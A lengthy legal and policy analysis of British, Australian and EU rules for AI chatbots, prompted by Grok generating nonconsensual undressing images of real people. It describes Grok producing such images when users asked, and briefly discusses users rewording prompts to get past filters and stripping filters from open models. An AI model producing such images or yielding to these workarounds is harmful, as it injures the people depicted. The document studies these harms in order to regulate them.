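Ofcom can't block a service itself. It has to ask a court for "business disruption measures", which can require advertisers and payment companies to stop working with a platform, or internet providers to cut off access to it in Britain. The court may order these only if they are appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the country. Ofcom reserves them for the most serious cases in which a company is still breaking the law. It calls this a high bar mainly because of those conditions, but also because blocking X would restrict freedom of expression by cutting off a great deal of lawful speech.

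The restrictions X introduced in January made it even less likely that Ofcom would apply for a block, since it would have to show that serious breaches were continuing. Ofcom had been prepared to go to court over a much smaller service, a suicide forum, and had warned the provider that it would apply swiftly if any breaches continued. Indonesia blocked Grok within days and lifted the block in three weeks, while Ofcom spent nearly 11 months without reaching a provisional view. The British procedure gives X a much better chance to defend itself and produces a decision that is more likely to be upheld in court, but it does little in the meantime to help the women in the pictures.

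### New offences for users and toolmakers

When Grok began producing fake images of people undressed, sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime in England and Wales, but making one was not. In June 2025, Parliament had approved an offence of making such images in the Data (Use and Access) Act, but had not set a date for it to take effect. Part 7 of the act makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Requesting such an image is a separate offence. Both offences have been in force since 6 February 2026.

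The offence of requesting an intimate image suits chatbots well because a prosecutor need not establish whether the user or the model "created" it. It covers requests made to Grok on X or in the standalone app. The definition of an intimate image includes images of people covered only by underwear, so it is broader than the nudity threshold in the American Take It Down Act, although it is less certain that a bikini counts. But these offences target users, many of whom are anonymous or abroad, and don't require companies to build safer systems.

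The government also wanted platforms to prevent the new crimes. The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) told Lord Davies in a letter that both would become "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act, so regulated services would have to keep the images off their platforms as well as remove them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, provides for this change. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), the Act also requires services to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. Both measures apply to regulated services, so they would not stop standalone Grok from making an image for one person.

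The same act bans nudification tools by making it an offence for individuals or companies to make, adapt or supply a generator of purported intimate images. A separate offence covers tools for generating child sexual abuse images, including AI models specially trained for that purpose, which earlier law had missed. The nudification ban takes effect only when a minister brings it into force by regulations, and it is unclear whether that had happened by early December.

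It's also unclear whether the ban could cover Grok. An offence about generators of intimate images has an obvious target in apps that only undress people, but it is much harder to apply to a general chatbot that edits holiday photographs and also undresses people when asked. Ministers seem to have had another measure in mind for general chatbots.

### The power to bring in chatbots

Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced in February 2026 that the government would seek a power to regulate chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not cover. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act, in force since 29 April, gives ministers that power. They may amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act by regulations, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit priority offences.

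The definition of an "AI service" covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that content is only a small part of the service, so it would include the standalone versions of Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Regulations could require providers to assess risks and prevent illegal output, as social networks must. The regulations could also apply to foreign companies with sufficient links to Britain, and could exempt particular kinds of service.

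The power itself imposes no duty on chatbots. A minister, Sarah Jones, told the House of Commons that general-purpose chatbots such as Grok "will have to proactively remove" illegal intimate images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), but this requirement will apply only after the government has written regulations and Parliament has approved them. The government must report on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it lays draft regulations first, and it does not appear to have laid any by early December. Standalone Grok's private pictures therefore remained outside the act's illegal-content duties almost a year after the scandal.

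The House of Lords had voted on 18 March for a tougher measure, which would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* describes. The government preferred regulation, and the offence does not seem to have survived in the final act. A criminal offence would have applied directly to developers, without waiting for new regulations. But no developer can rule out every illegal answer, so the offence's effect would have depended heavily on how much failure the law tolerated. Regulation handles that problem better, because a regulator can consider whether the developer's precautions were reasonable.

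The government's approach has critics too. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, thinks the act is already too prescriptive and that chatbots would need special rules on top. A critic interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* objected to the breadth of the ministers' powers. That objection seems strong, because Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but can't rewrite them, and a future government could use the same power to set rules that nobody discussed in 2026. The danger is somewhat limited because the power covers only illegal content, so ministers can't use it to ban a chatbot's lawful but rude remarks about them.

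That restriction also leaves out much of what worries people about companion chatbots, such as encouraging a lonely teenager to depend on a program, which is not a crime. A second law of April 2026, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features, and the consultation that preceded its use covered age and time limits for chatbots. Any such rules would supplement an act whose results so far are disappointing. In November the chair of the Lords committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began.

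### Australia's wider net

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 also predates ChatGPT, but it has a catch-all category, "designated internet services", which covers most websites and apps that are not social networks, messaging services or broadcasters' streaming services. A standalone chatbot can fall into this category even if its users never interact with each other and it never searches the web.

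The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that fought X in court in 2024 over removing a video worldwide, enforces the act partly through industry codes. Industry associations draft a code for each part of the internet business. Once the commissioner registers a code, every company in that part must comply, even if it did not help write it. If a draft is too weak, the commissioner can impose a standard instead. Breaches can lead to penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

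Two sets of these rules matter most for chatbots:

- A standard in force since 22 December 2024 covers child sexual abuse and pro-terrorist material. It requires AI services that could generate such material to assess the risk and take measures against it.
- Codes that the commissioner registered in September 2025, in force since 9 March 2026, protect children from material that is legal for adults. Companion chatbots and other AI services that are likely to produce sexual content, serious violence or encouragement to self-harm must keep it from children, with age checks where the risk is high.

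The codes therefore cover the private text conversations that the British act mostly misses. In October 2025, before the codes took effect, the commissioner used another part of the Australian act to make four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, explain how they were protecting children.

The 2024 standard had already affected nudification sites. In 2025 the commissioner warned a company based in Britain that had failed to stop people from using its services to make abuse images of children. The services drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and the company blocked Australian users that November. Ofcom had been able to fine such a site only over age checks, while the Australian regulator could object to what the tool made. But the company did not have to make its tool safe for users elsewhere.

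The commissioner's response to Grok was more limited. In early January 2026 her office said complaints about Grok's sexualised images had risen from almost none to several within a couple of weeks. It asked X in writing about its safeguards and pointed out that the standard on abuse material applied to both X and Grok. It had also examined reports of possible child exploitation images, but found that the images did not meet the legal threshold and issued no removal notices for them. The codes on children's access would not take effect for another two months.

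Those codes would not have solved the main problem, because they keep children from seeing sexual material, while most of the undressing images showed women and the people requesting them could have been adults. The commissioner handles such images mainly through a separate scheme for image-based abuse, under which a victim complains and the office can order removal within 24 hours. That scheme deals with images one at a time, but Grok was producing millions of them.

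Parliament has since passed a broader law. The government published a draft on 7 September, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Australian Government, 2026), and the bill passed in November. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that it covers chatbot providers by name and requires services to deal with risks from their features and tools as well as their content. A photo-altering feature would be one example. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house added a duty to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, though children may still use chatbots.

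*Australia chatbot liability* (2026), from the finance news site Called It, gives the maximum fine as 5 per cent of revenue or A$109.2 million and reports that users will be able to sue providers that breach the duty. A right to sue would matter to someone whose complaint a regulator has set aside, but it may help users more than the people they target. A woman whom a stranger digitally undresses in a photo with Grok may never have used it herself, so the right would help her only if the courts let non-users claim as well.

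## Duties to assess and reduce risk: the EU's Digital Services Act

EU law has required X to assess the risks of its own service since August 2023, more than two years before the undressing images. The duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation that applies in all 27 member states. The act sets basic rules for every intermediary, such as how to handle reports of illegal posts. It sets much stricter rules for very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates and supervises these services. The list had grown to 28 by the end of August 2026.

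An order about a particular post, like those that Turkish courts send to X, deals with content that has already been published. A risk duty instead requires the company to assess in advance what could go wrong, take precautions and let an outside auditor check them. The company can break this duty before anyone is harmed, and can comply with it even if some illegal posts get through.

Britain's Online Safety Act also imposes risk duties, but for adults these mostly concern illegal content. The DSA's duties also cover risks from lawful material, such as effects on elections or mental health.

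### Adding an image editor to a social network

Suppose a social network with 100 million users in the EU wants to let people alter any photograph on the site by tagging a chatbot. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, together with the rules on audits, would require the company to do roughly the following:

1. Decide whether the feature needs its own assessment. The company must assess its risks every year, and also before it introduces any function likely to have a "critical impact" on them. A tool for editing strangers' photographs on a site of that size almost certainly qualifies.
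2. Identify the risks. Article 34 groups them under illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate, elections and public security; and gender-based violence, public health, children and wellbeing. The image editor clearly raises all of these except the risks to debate, elections and security, and a fake picture of a candidate could raise those too.
3. Examine how the service contributes. The company has to consider its design, its moderation and its recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. In this case a stranger needs only one line of text, the picture appears under the victim's own post, and the recommender may then show it to thousands of people.
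4. Estimate how severe and how likely the harm is. Staff could try a few thousand requests in several languages and count how often the tool undresses someone.
5. Choose precautions. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures that fit the particular risks. The company could refuse sexualised edits of real people, send results privately or postpone the launch. A label saying that a picture is artificial would reduce deception, but it would do little for the woman in the picture.
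6. Keep the evidence and submit to an independent audit every year. The company pays the auditor, and later publishes its assessment and the audit report without the confidential parts.

Article 34 covers risks from the way people use a service as well as from its design, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The company therefore can't defend itself by saying that users typed the requests. That defence is stronger in disputes over immunity, where a court has to decide whether a picture is the company's content or the user's.

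The Commission has begun to reject risk assessments that are too general. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of studying its own service, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate. An assessment that discussed online deepfakes in general without testing the new image editor would have the same defect.

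On 3 December 2026 the Commission took a similar view of Meta's precautions against fraudulent advertising. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), it objects that Meta had not sufficiently examined the specific tactics scammers use, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply.

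Assessing risk will be unusually hard for a chatbot company. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that generative AI changes quickly through new models and features, and that companies have little guidance on how to assess it. A company could not carry out a full study before every edit to a system prompt, but it could decide beforehand which kinds of edit require a test. Those should include changes like the one behind the July 2025 posts.

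### The Commission's case on Grok

The European Commission opened its investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026, twelve days after X announced limits on pictures of real people. Part of the case may be fairly easy to prove. X had been adding Grok's functions to its service since 2024, and the Commission is investigating whether X sent it a special risk report before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* states that X made no risk assessment before it integrated Grok. If the Commission establishes that, it won't need to show how many of the pictures were illegal. It will have more difficulty proving that X's precautions were inadequate, because "reasonable" and "proportionate" are open to argument.

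According to heise online, the Commission could not act directly against an AI system such as Grok at the time, because the EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force. It therefore used Grok's connection with X, a designated platform. The investigation covers the deployment of Grok's functions in X but does not appear to cover Grok's own website and app.

The Commission would find it hard to designate standalone Grok separately. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in the last quarter of 2025. Grok would reach the threshold of 45 million only if more than half of them were in the EU. Even then, the Commission would have to classify it as a platform or a search engine.

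On the same day, the Commission extended a case from December 2023 to cover all the systemic risks of X's recommender system, including the effects of X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to the press release reprinted by IT-Online. If Grok ranks provocative posts more highly, it can change what millions of people read without writing anything itself. The Commission has since reached a broadly similar preliminary finding against TikTok, whose feed it thinks draws users into "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

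Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, notes that the Commission may impose measures during the investigation if X does not change its service significantly. It may also accept binding promises from X. The Commission appears to have done neither over Grok, and by early December 2026 it had apparently issued no preliminary findings.

### Is Grok a "related system"?

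X left Grok out of all three annual risk reports that Vergnolle studied. The later two omissions are much harder to defend than the first, which is easy to excuse because X's first assessment was due in August 2023 and xAI did not release Grok until that November.

The risk assessment required by Article 34 must cover a designated service and its "related systems", including algorithmic ones, but the act does not say how closely related they must be. X could argue that Grok is a separate product of a separate company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it in its assessment.

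That seems right for Grok's public replies, which appear on X under X's terms of service and can be read without visiting another website. The standalone app is a harder case, because it shares an owner and a model with the version on X but people can use it without opening the social network. If a shared owner and model were enough to require an assessment, a platform might have to assess almost everything its group makes, but if they didn't count at all, it could move a risky feature to a sister company and leave it out of the report. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the Grok case to set clear limits, so that platforms can't exclude integrated services at will.

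X's treatment of child abuse imagery shows why the omission matters. In one report, X called such imagery a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls sufficient. That rating may have been defensible for known images, but a tool that makes new ones creates a different risk because no database contains them yet. Vergnolle also found that the reports treated protecting children mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to X. However, a child whose selfie a stranger alters may not have an account.

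### The €120 million fine

X has already received one fine under the DSA, but it has nothing to do with Grok. The Commission imposed it on 5 December 2025, in the first decision of its kind under the act, as Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes. All the grounds concern transparency:

- X sold blue "verified" ticks to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. The Commission considered this deceptive, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025).
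- Its public archive of advertisements was incomplete and hard to use.
- It did not give researchers proper access to public data.

X's failure over researchers' access has some bearing on Grok, because most public knowledge of the number of undressing images comes from outsiders who collected posts from X. In July 2026 X promised to give eligible researchers free access and to stop forbidding them to collect public data with automated tools. A board of national regulators considered X's overall plan insufficient, mainly because of its provisions on auditing. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry it out.

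heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three actions that X's companies and Musk brought against the fine on 16 February 2026. The actions are before the EU's General Court, where the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The court does not appear to have ruled.

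One of these actions could affect the Grok case. The Commission had treated Musk, X.AI Holdings and the companies that run X as a single economic entity. X.AI Holdings disputes this, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). It also objects that the Commission never designated it, and that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed. A fine under the DSA can reach 6 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover, so the maximum depends on who counts as the provider. If X.AI Holdings wins on the single-entity point, the Commission could still fine the Dublin company over Grok, but the fine would probably be based on a much smaller turnover.

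### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service to receive the DSA's strictest duties in its own right. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, that figure covers only ChatGPT's search function. The Commission has not endorsed OpenAI's calculation method, but the figure would have to be more than three times too high for ChatGPT to fall below the designation threshold.

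Lawyers have argued about whether ChatGPT meets the DSA's definition of a search engine. Article 3 defines one as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, and that "returns results in any format". ChatGPT can search the web, and the definition does not require a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued on this basis that a service that works as a search engine should have the same duties. OpenAI is also poorly placed to object, because its own transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the basic rules for search engines since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

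This argument is weakest on the term "intermediary service", because ChatGPT composes its answers itself. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore doubts that generating content is equivalent to what a search engine typically does, and notes that legislators wrote the definition in 2022, before such systems became important. Verfassungsblog suggests that ChatGPT acts as a host because it stores users' feedback. This isn't convincing, because storing feedback makes OpenAI the host of that feedback, not of ChatGPT's answers. When Verfassungsblog published its argument in February, no court had ruled on how the definition applies to generative AI.

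The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine but could have called it a platform, and *Between Search and Platform* (2026) proposes treating it as a hybrid of the two. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* warns that the platform label might have helped OpenAI claim safe harbour, as though the model's answers were third-party material that the company only hosted. Search engines are also intermediaries by definition, so the Commission's choice does not entirely remove that risk.

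### Conversations without a search

Most people use ChatGPT for conversation as well as search, and much of that conversation does not draw on the web. According to The Next Web, which draws on reporting by Politico, the designation leaves such conversation largely uncovered. The strict duties should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but they may not apply if she then discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, fears that emotional dependency and manipulative design will also fall outside these duties.

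Vermeulen and Lemoine are more optimistic. They point out that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the chat function may count as a related system. The Commission's announcement, reprinted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says the Commission has the power to investigate "any related system".

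Their view seems stronger for faults in the model itself. The same model writes answers with and without a search, so if its training makes it repeat a slur or a false claim about an election, OpenAI should find that fault when it assesses the search function. Without the argument about related systems, it is harder to include a risk that arises only in long private conversations, or a request to undress the woman in an uploaded photograph, which involves no search. The full decision had not appeared when The Next Web wrote about it, so both sides had to guess its exact scope.

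The starting date for OpenAI's additional duties is uncertain. The company has four months from the day the Commission notified it, which the Commission describes as "by January 2027". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December 2026. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which doesn't fit a four-month period starting on 31 August. The additional duties had therefore probably not begun by early December, although the basic rules for search engines already applied.

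### Do risk duties avoid censorship?

Under risk duties, officials do not have to rule on individual remarks, as the Commission's response to Poland's complaint showed. A company that tests an update for abusive answers before release may prevent thousands of insults without any official reading one. Turkish judges, by contrast, must deal with Grok's answers after people have read them.

Yet a risk duty can also suppress lawful speech, and less visibly than an order to remove a post. Harm to public debate is a vague category, and a company that fears a fine of 6 per cent of its turnover might make its chatbot refuse political questions. A removal order identifies what officials want taken down, so someone can challenge it in court, but users of a chatbot trained to avoid a subject may never learn that a regulator's concerns played a part.

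The DSA offers some protection against this. A company must consider fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when it assesses risks and, under Article 35, when it chooses precautions. The Commission did not fine X or Temu for anyone's opinions. The objection has little force against a rule that a chatbot must not digitally undress strangers. It would become serious if the Commission started telling companies how a chatbot should discuss a particular politician or party.

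### How long the cases take

The DSA sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. These dates come mostly from the European Commission's list of its enforcement actions:

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | July 2026 |
| Meta, fraudulent advertising | April 2024 | December 2026 | None so far |
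| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | May 2026 |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | None known by early December 2026 | None so far |

The completed cases took between 19 and 28 months. At that pace, the Commission would decide on Grok between August 2027 and May 2028, so more than ten months without preliminary findings is normal. The Commission was also slow to designate ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 120.4 million users of its search function in October 2025, and the Commission hoped to decide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The Commission did not designate ChatGPT until the end of August.

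One earlier case suggests that the DSA can be used to respond quickly, although Verfassungsblog concludes that it can't. On 22 April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to impose interim measures on TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days. The Commission could have threatened X with interim measures over Grok in the first days of January, when the pictures were spreading fastest. By the time the Commission opened its case, X had already announced its own restrictions.

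*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises EU rules more broadly, arguing that they act only after the harm, set no fixed deadline for removing sexual deepfakes, and impose their strictest duties on the largest platforms while most of the material is on small sites. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. That count includes members whose names merely appeared beside advertisements for an undressing app. The search found live manipulated images of eight members, all women.

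Their first criticism describes what happened with Grok fairly well, but it is not quite fair to the DSA as written, since Article 34 requires an assessment before a risky feature goes live. Their point about small sites is harder to answer, because better risk reports from X would not affect a website that the Commission has never designated.

### Companies that assess themselves

There are practical reasons to have companies assess their own products, even though they have an obvious incentive to find the risks small. X's engineers know about a planned feature months before any regulator does, and only they can easily test it in advance. If officials had to approve every change, they would need a large technical staff and considerable power over what chatbots say.

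The arrangement works only if somebody checks the assessments and bad ones have consequences. Audits help, but an auditor who examines only the risks a company has listed may miss a whole product that it left out. The Commission can look beyond that list. In its preliminary findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, it called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" and said the company had not properly considered outside evidence. X had plenty of outside evidence about Grok by January 2026, but much of it appeared after the photo-altering feature launched, so the Commission will also have to establish what X knew before then.

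The EU's ban on nudification systems took effect the same week Vergnolle's article was published. She questions whether the EU needed to add the ban before it had vigorously enforced existing duties. X had been subject to those duties for more than two years, but no assessment of Grok had been published. OpenAI will soon have to make a similar choice about what to include in its first report. If it leaves out conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web, the Commission will have to decide whether the DSA permits that.

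## Rules on the AI system itself: bans and approval before release

The Digital Services Act applies to a chatbot only as part of a platform or search engine. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies to the AI system itself. Product safety law lets authorities take a dangerous toaster off the market before it hurts anyone, and the AI Act similarly lets them act against a chatbot because of what it can produce, even if nobody has published the result. The act therefore covers pictures that people make in the standalone Grok app and never share, which neither Ofcom nor the European Commission could easily pursue in January 2026.

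The EU bans AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, but it lets companies release a chatbot without prior approval. China requires companies to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public.

### The ban of 2 December 2026

During the Grok scandal, the AI Act set no firm limit on creating sexual images of real people. Its closest provision was a duty to label deepfakes. Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that a label doesn't prevent such images or give victims any redress.

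The Commission had proposed a bill in November 2025 to simplify the act and postpone some of its duties. Parliament and the member states' governments both added a ban in their negotiating positions, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* dates to March 2026. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Most of the bill concerned other matters, so the vote doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

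The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two kinds of system to the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act:

- systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent
- systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, as EU criminal law defines it.

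A company may not put on the market an AI system intended to make this material. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the output, take foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the company notices or others report. Regulators therefore don't have to decide whether pictures like Grok's come from a malfunction or a deliberate choice.

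The ban probably misses most of the undressing images. Its preamble, which guides interpretation, lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts or nipples. It expressly excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. Seck and Maier had warned in March that many of Grok's bikini pictures might fall outside the proposals. The final text kept the limit, so a chatbot could still edit pictures of strangers to show them in ordinary swimwear, although the ban might cover a string bikini that exposes the buttocks.

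### Weak filters, good filters and open models

Suppose a user uploads a colleague's photograph to a general chatbot, types "take her clothes off" and receives a realistic nude. If the same request works for other users and photographs, the output is reproducible, and after January 2026 no company could claim it was unforeseeable. If the chatbot has only weak filters, it is a prohibited system, even if nearly everyone uses it for homework and holiday planning. The company can make it lawful again by adding safeguards. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting use, and acting on complaints.

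If a chatbot almost always refuses but a determined user finds wording that gets past its filters, that single success probably doesn't make the system illegal. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. But the company must allow for foreseeable tricks, and rewording a request is hardly a significant technical modification. Once the trick appears on a forum, the company must respond. Musk's explanation in January, "adversarial hacking", would excuse at most a first failure.

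The regulation does not set an acceptable failure rate. Seck and Maier wanted companies to explain how their safeguards work in enough detail for outsiders to test them. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Until the Commission finishes them, a company with decent but imperfect filters can't be sure it complies.

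The test is hardest to apply to a model that anyone can download. Article 5 still covers open-source software, much of which is exempt from other parts of the act. Users can remove any filter that comes with the model, and the legal question is how much work that takes. Retraining a model to draw nudity that was absent from its training data is probably a significant technical modification, but deleting the one line of code that switches on a filter probably isn't. A developer who kept sexual images out of the training data is therefore in a stronger position than one who relied on a removable filter. The preamble requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, which is sensible because developers can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded.

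The ban clearly covers someone who turns a downloaded model into an undressing website, because that person has made a new system with a prohibited purpose. It is unclear whether the ban covers "gateway" sites, which only link to such tools. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to cover these sites, as well as the misuse of open models. They found 22 members of the European Parliament on pages that put a link to an undressing app beside their biography or portrait.

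The regulation also helps people who test safeguards. Its preamble says the ban on systems that make child abuse material should not prevent legitimate testing where national law allows it. A company in a country that allows this testing has more legal certainty than an American one.

### What providers, deployers and private users must do

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally. The provider must build the safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the forbidden material, so a designer who uses a badly protected chatbot to draw landscapes does not break it.

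The act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A man who uses an AI system to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude for his own amusement is therefore not a deployer, and he can face only criminal charges or a civil claim.

Providers may still offer tools for making sexual images of real people who consent, but they need a way to collect and prove that consent. Seck and Maier see a privacy risk in this requirement, especially for sex workers, who might have to identify themselves to more companies.

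The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. An undressing site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore pay at most €70,000.

### Enforcing the ban against a company outside the EU

The act applies to companies anywhere in the world if they place an AI system on the EU market or if people use its output in the EU, as the law firm Cooley explains. Systems already on sale are not exempt. Grok has had to comply since 2 December, but the Commission can't use the new ban to punish anyone for the January pictures.

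The AI Office, a department of the Commission, has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot) when the same company or group provides both. It has the same responsibility for systems that belong to a very large platform or search engine. It therefore supervises Grok on X, standalone Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. National authorities supervise most other systems, including the typical undressing site that runs on somebody else's model.

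The AI Office can demand access to a system, carry out inspections, accept binding promises and order corrections. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover until the company obeys, and it can take a system off the market. If a national authority reports a suspected breach, the office has four months to say whether it will act. Individuals can also complain or go to court themselves, so a woman whose photo a stranger has altered to show her undressed does not have to wait for a regulator to notice the image.

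For Grok on X, the preamble makes the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point, and both sets of enforcers must avoid punishing the same conduct twice. Standalone Grok has no such assessment, so the AI Office may find it simpler to begin with that version, which other regulators had the most trouble reaching. The office does not appear to have opened a case by early December.

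The first days of the ban show that small operators are much harder to reach. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found most of the biggest undressing sites still accessible in at least two EU countries. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites were online on the first afternoon. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to have disappeared was governed by Estonian law. One site on one day is weak evidence, but an EU authority can put more pressure on a business in Estonia than on one with no known address.

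A site that is still online is not necessarily illegal. Mantzarlis notes that outsiders couldn't verify the sites' safeguards, although NewsIreland.EU reports that the researchers warned there were no meaningful ones.

Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to 81 members of the European Parliament cited in The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law. These gaps matter little for Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, because the AI Office supervises them. NewsIreland.EU expects Ireland's new AI authority to lead enforcement because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there, but the AI Office is responsible for chatbots that those companies build on their own models.

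On the day the ban began, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to question Apple, Google and Meta about undressing apps on their services. An app store can stop offering an app even when nobody can find its maker. (Britain is using criminal law against similar tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives its police guidance on the offences.)

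### Powers over the model, and the code of practice

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to enforce the act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can demand documents, examine a model, require corrections and, in serious cases, have a company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers would mean ending the service in the EU, but recalling a model that thousands of people have already downloaded would achieve much less.

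The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". It also has to wait for some older models, because companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. These include whichever model wrote the July 2025 posts.

The duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also deal with possible large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes.

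Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, the four companies responded differently:

| Company | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
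| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

xAI called the other parts of the code harmful to innovation, and Meta objected that the code went further than the act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in its own way that it fulfils them.

xAI's signature did not commit it to preventing the undressing images. Under the safety chapter, a company has considerable freedom to decide which risks beyond a short fixed list it will study, and Seck and Maier point out that it can leave out intimate images. xAI signed about five months before Grok began undressing people in large numbers.

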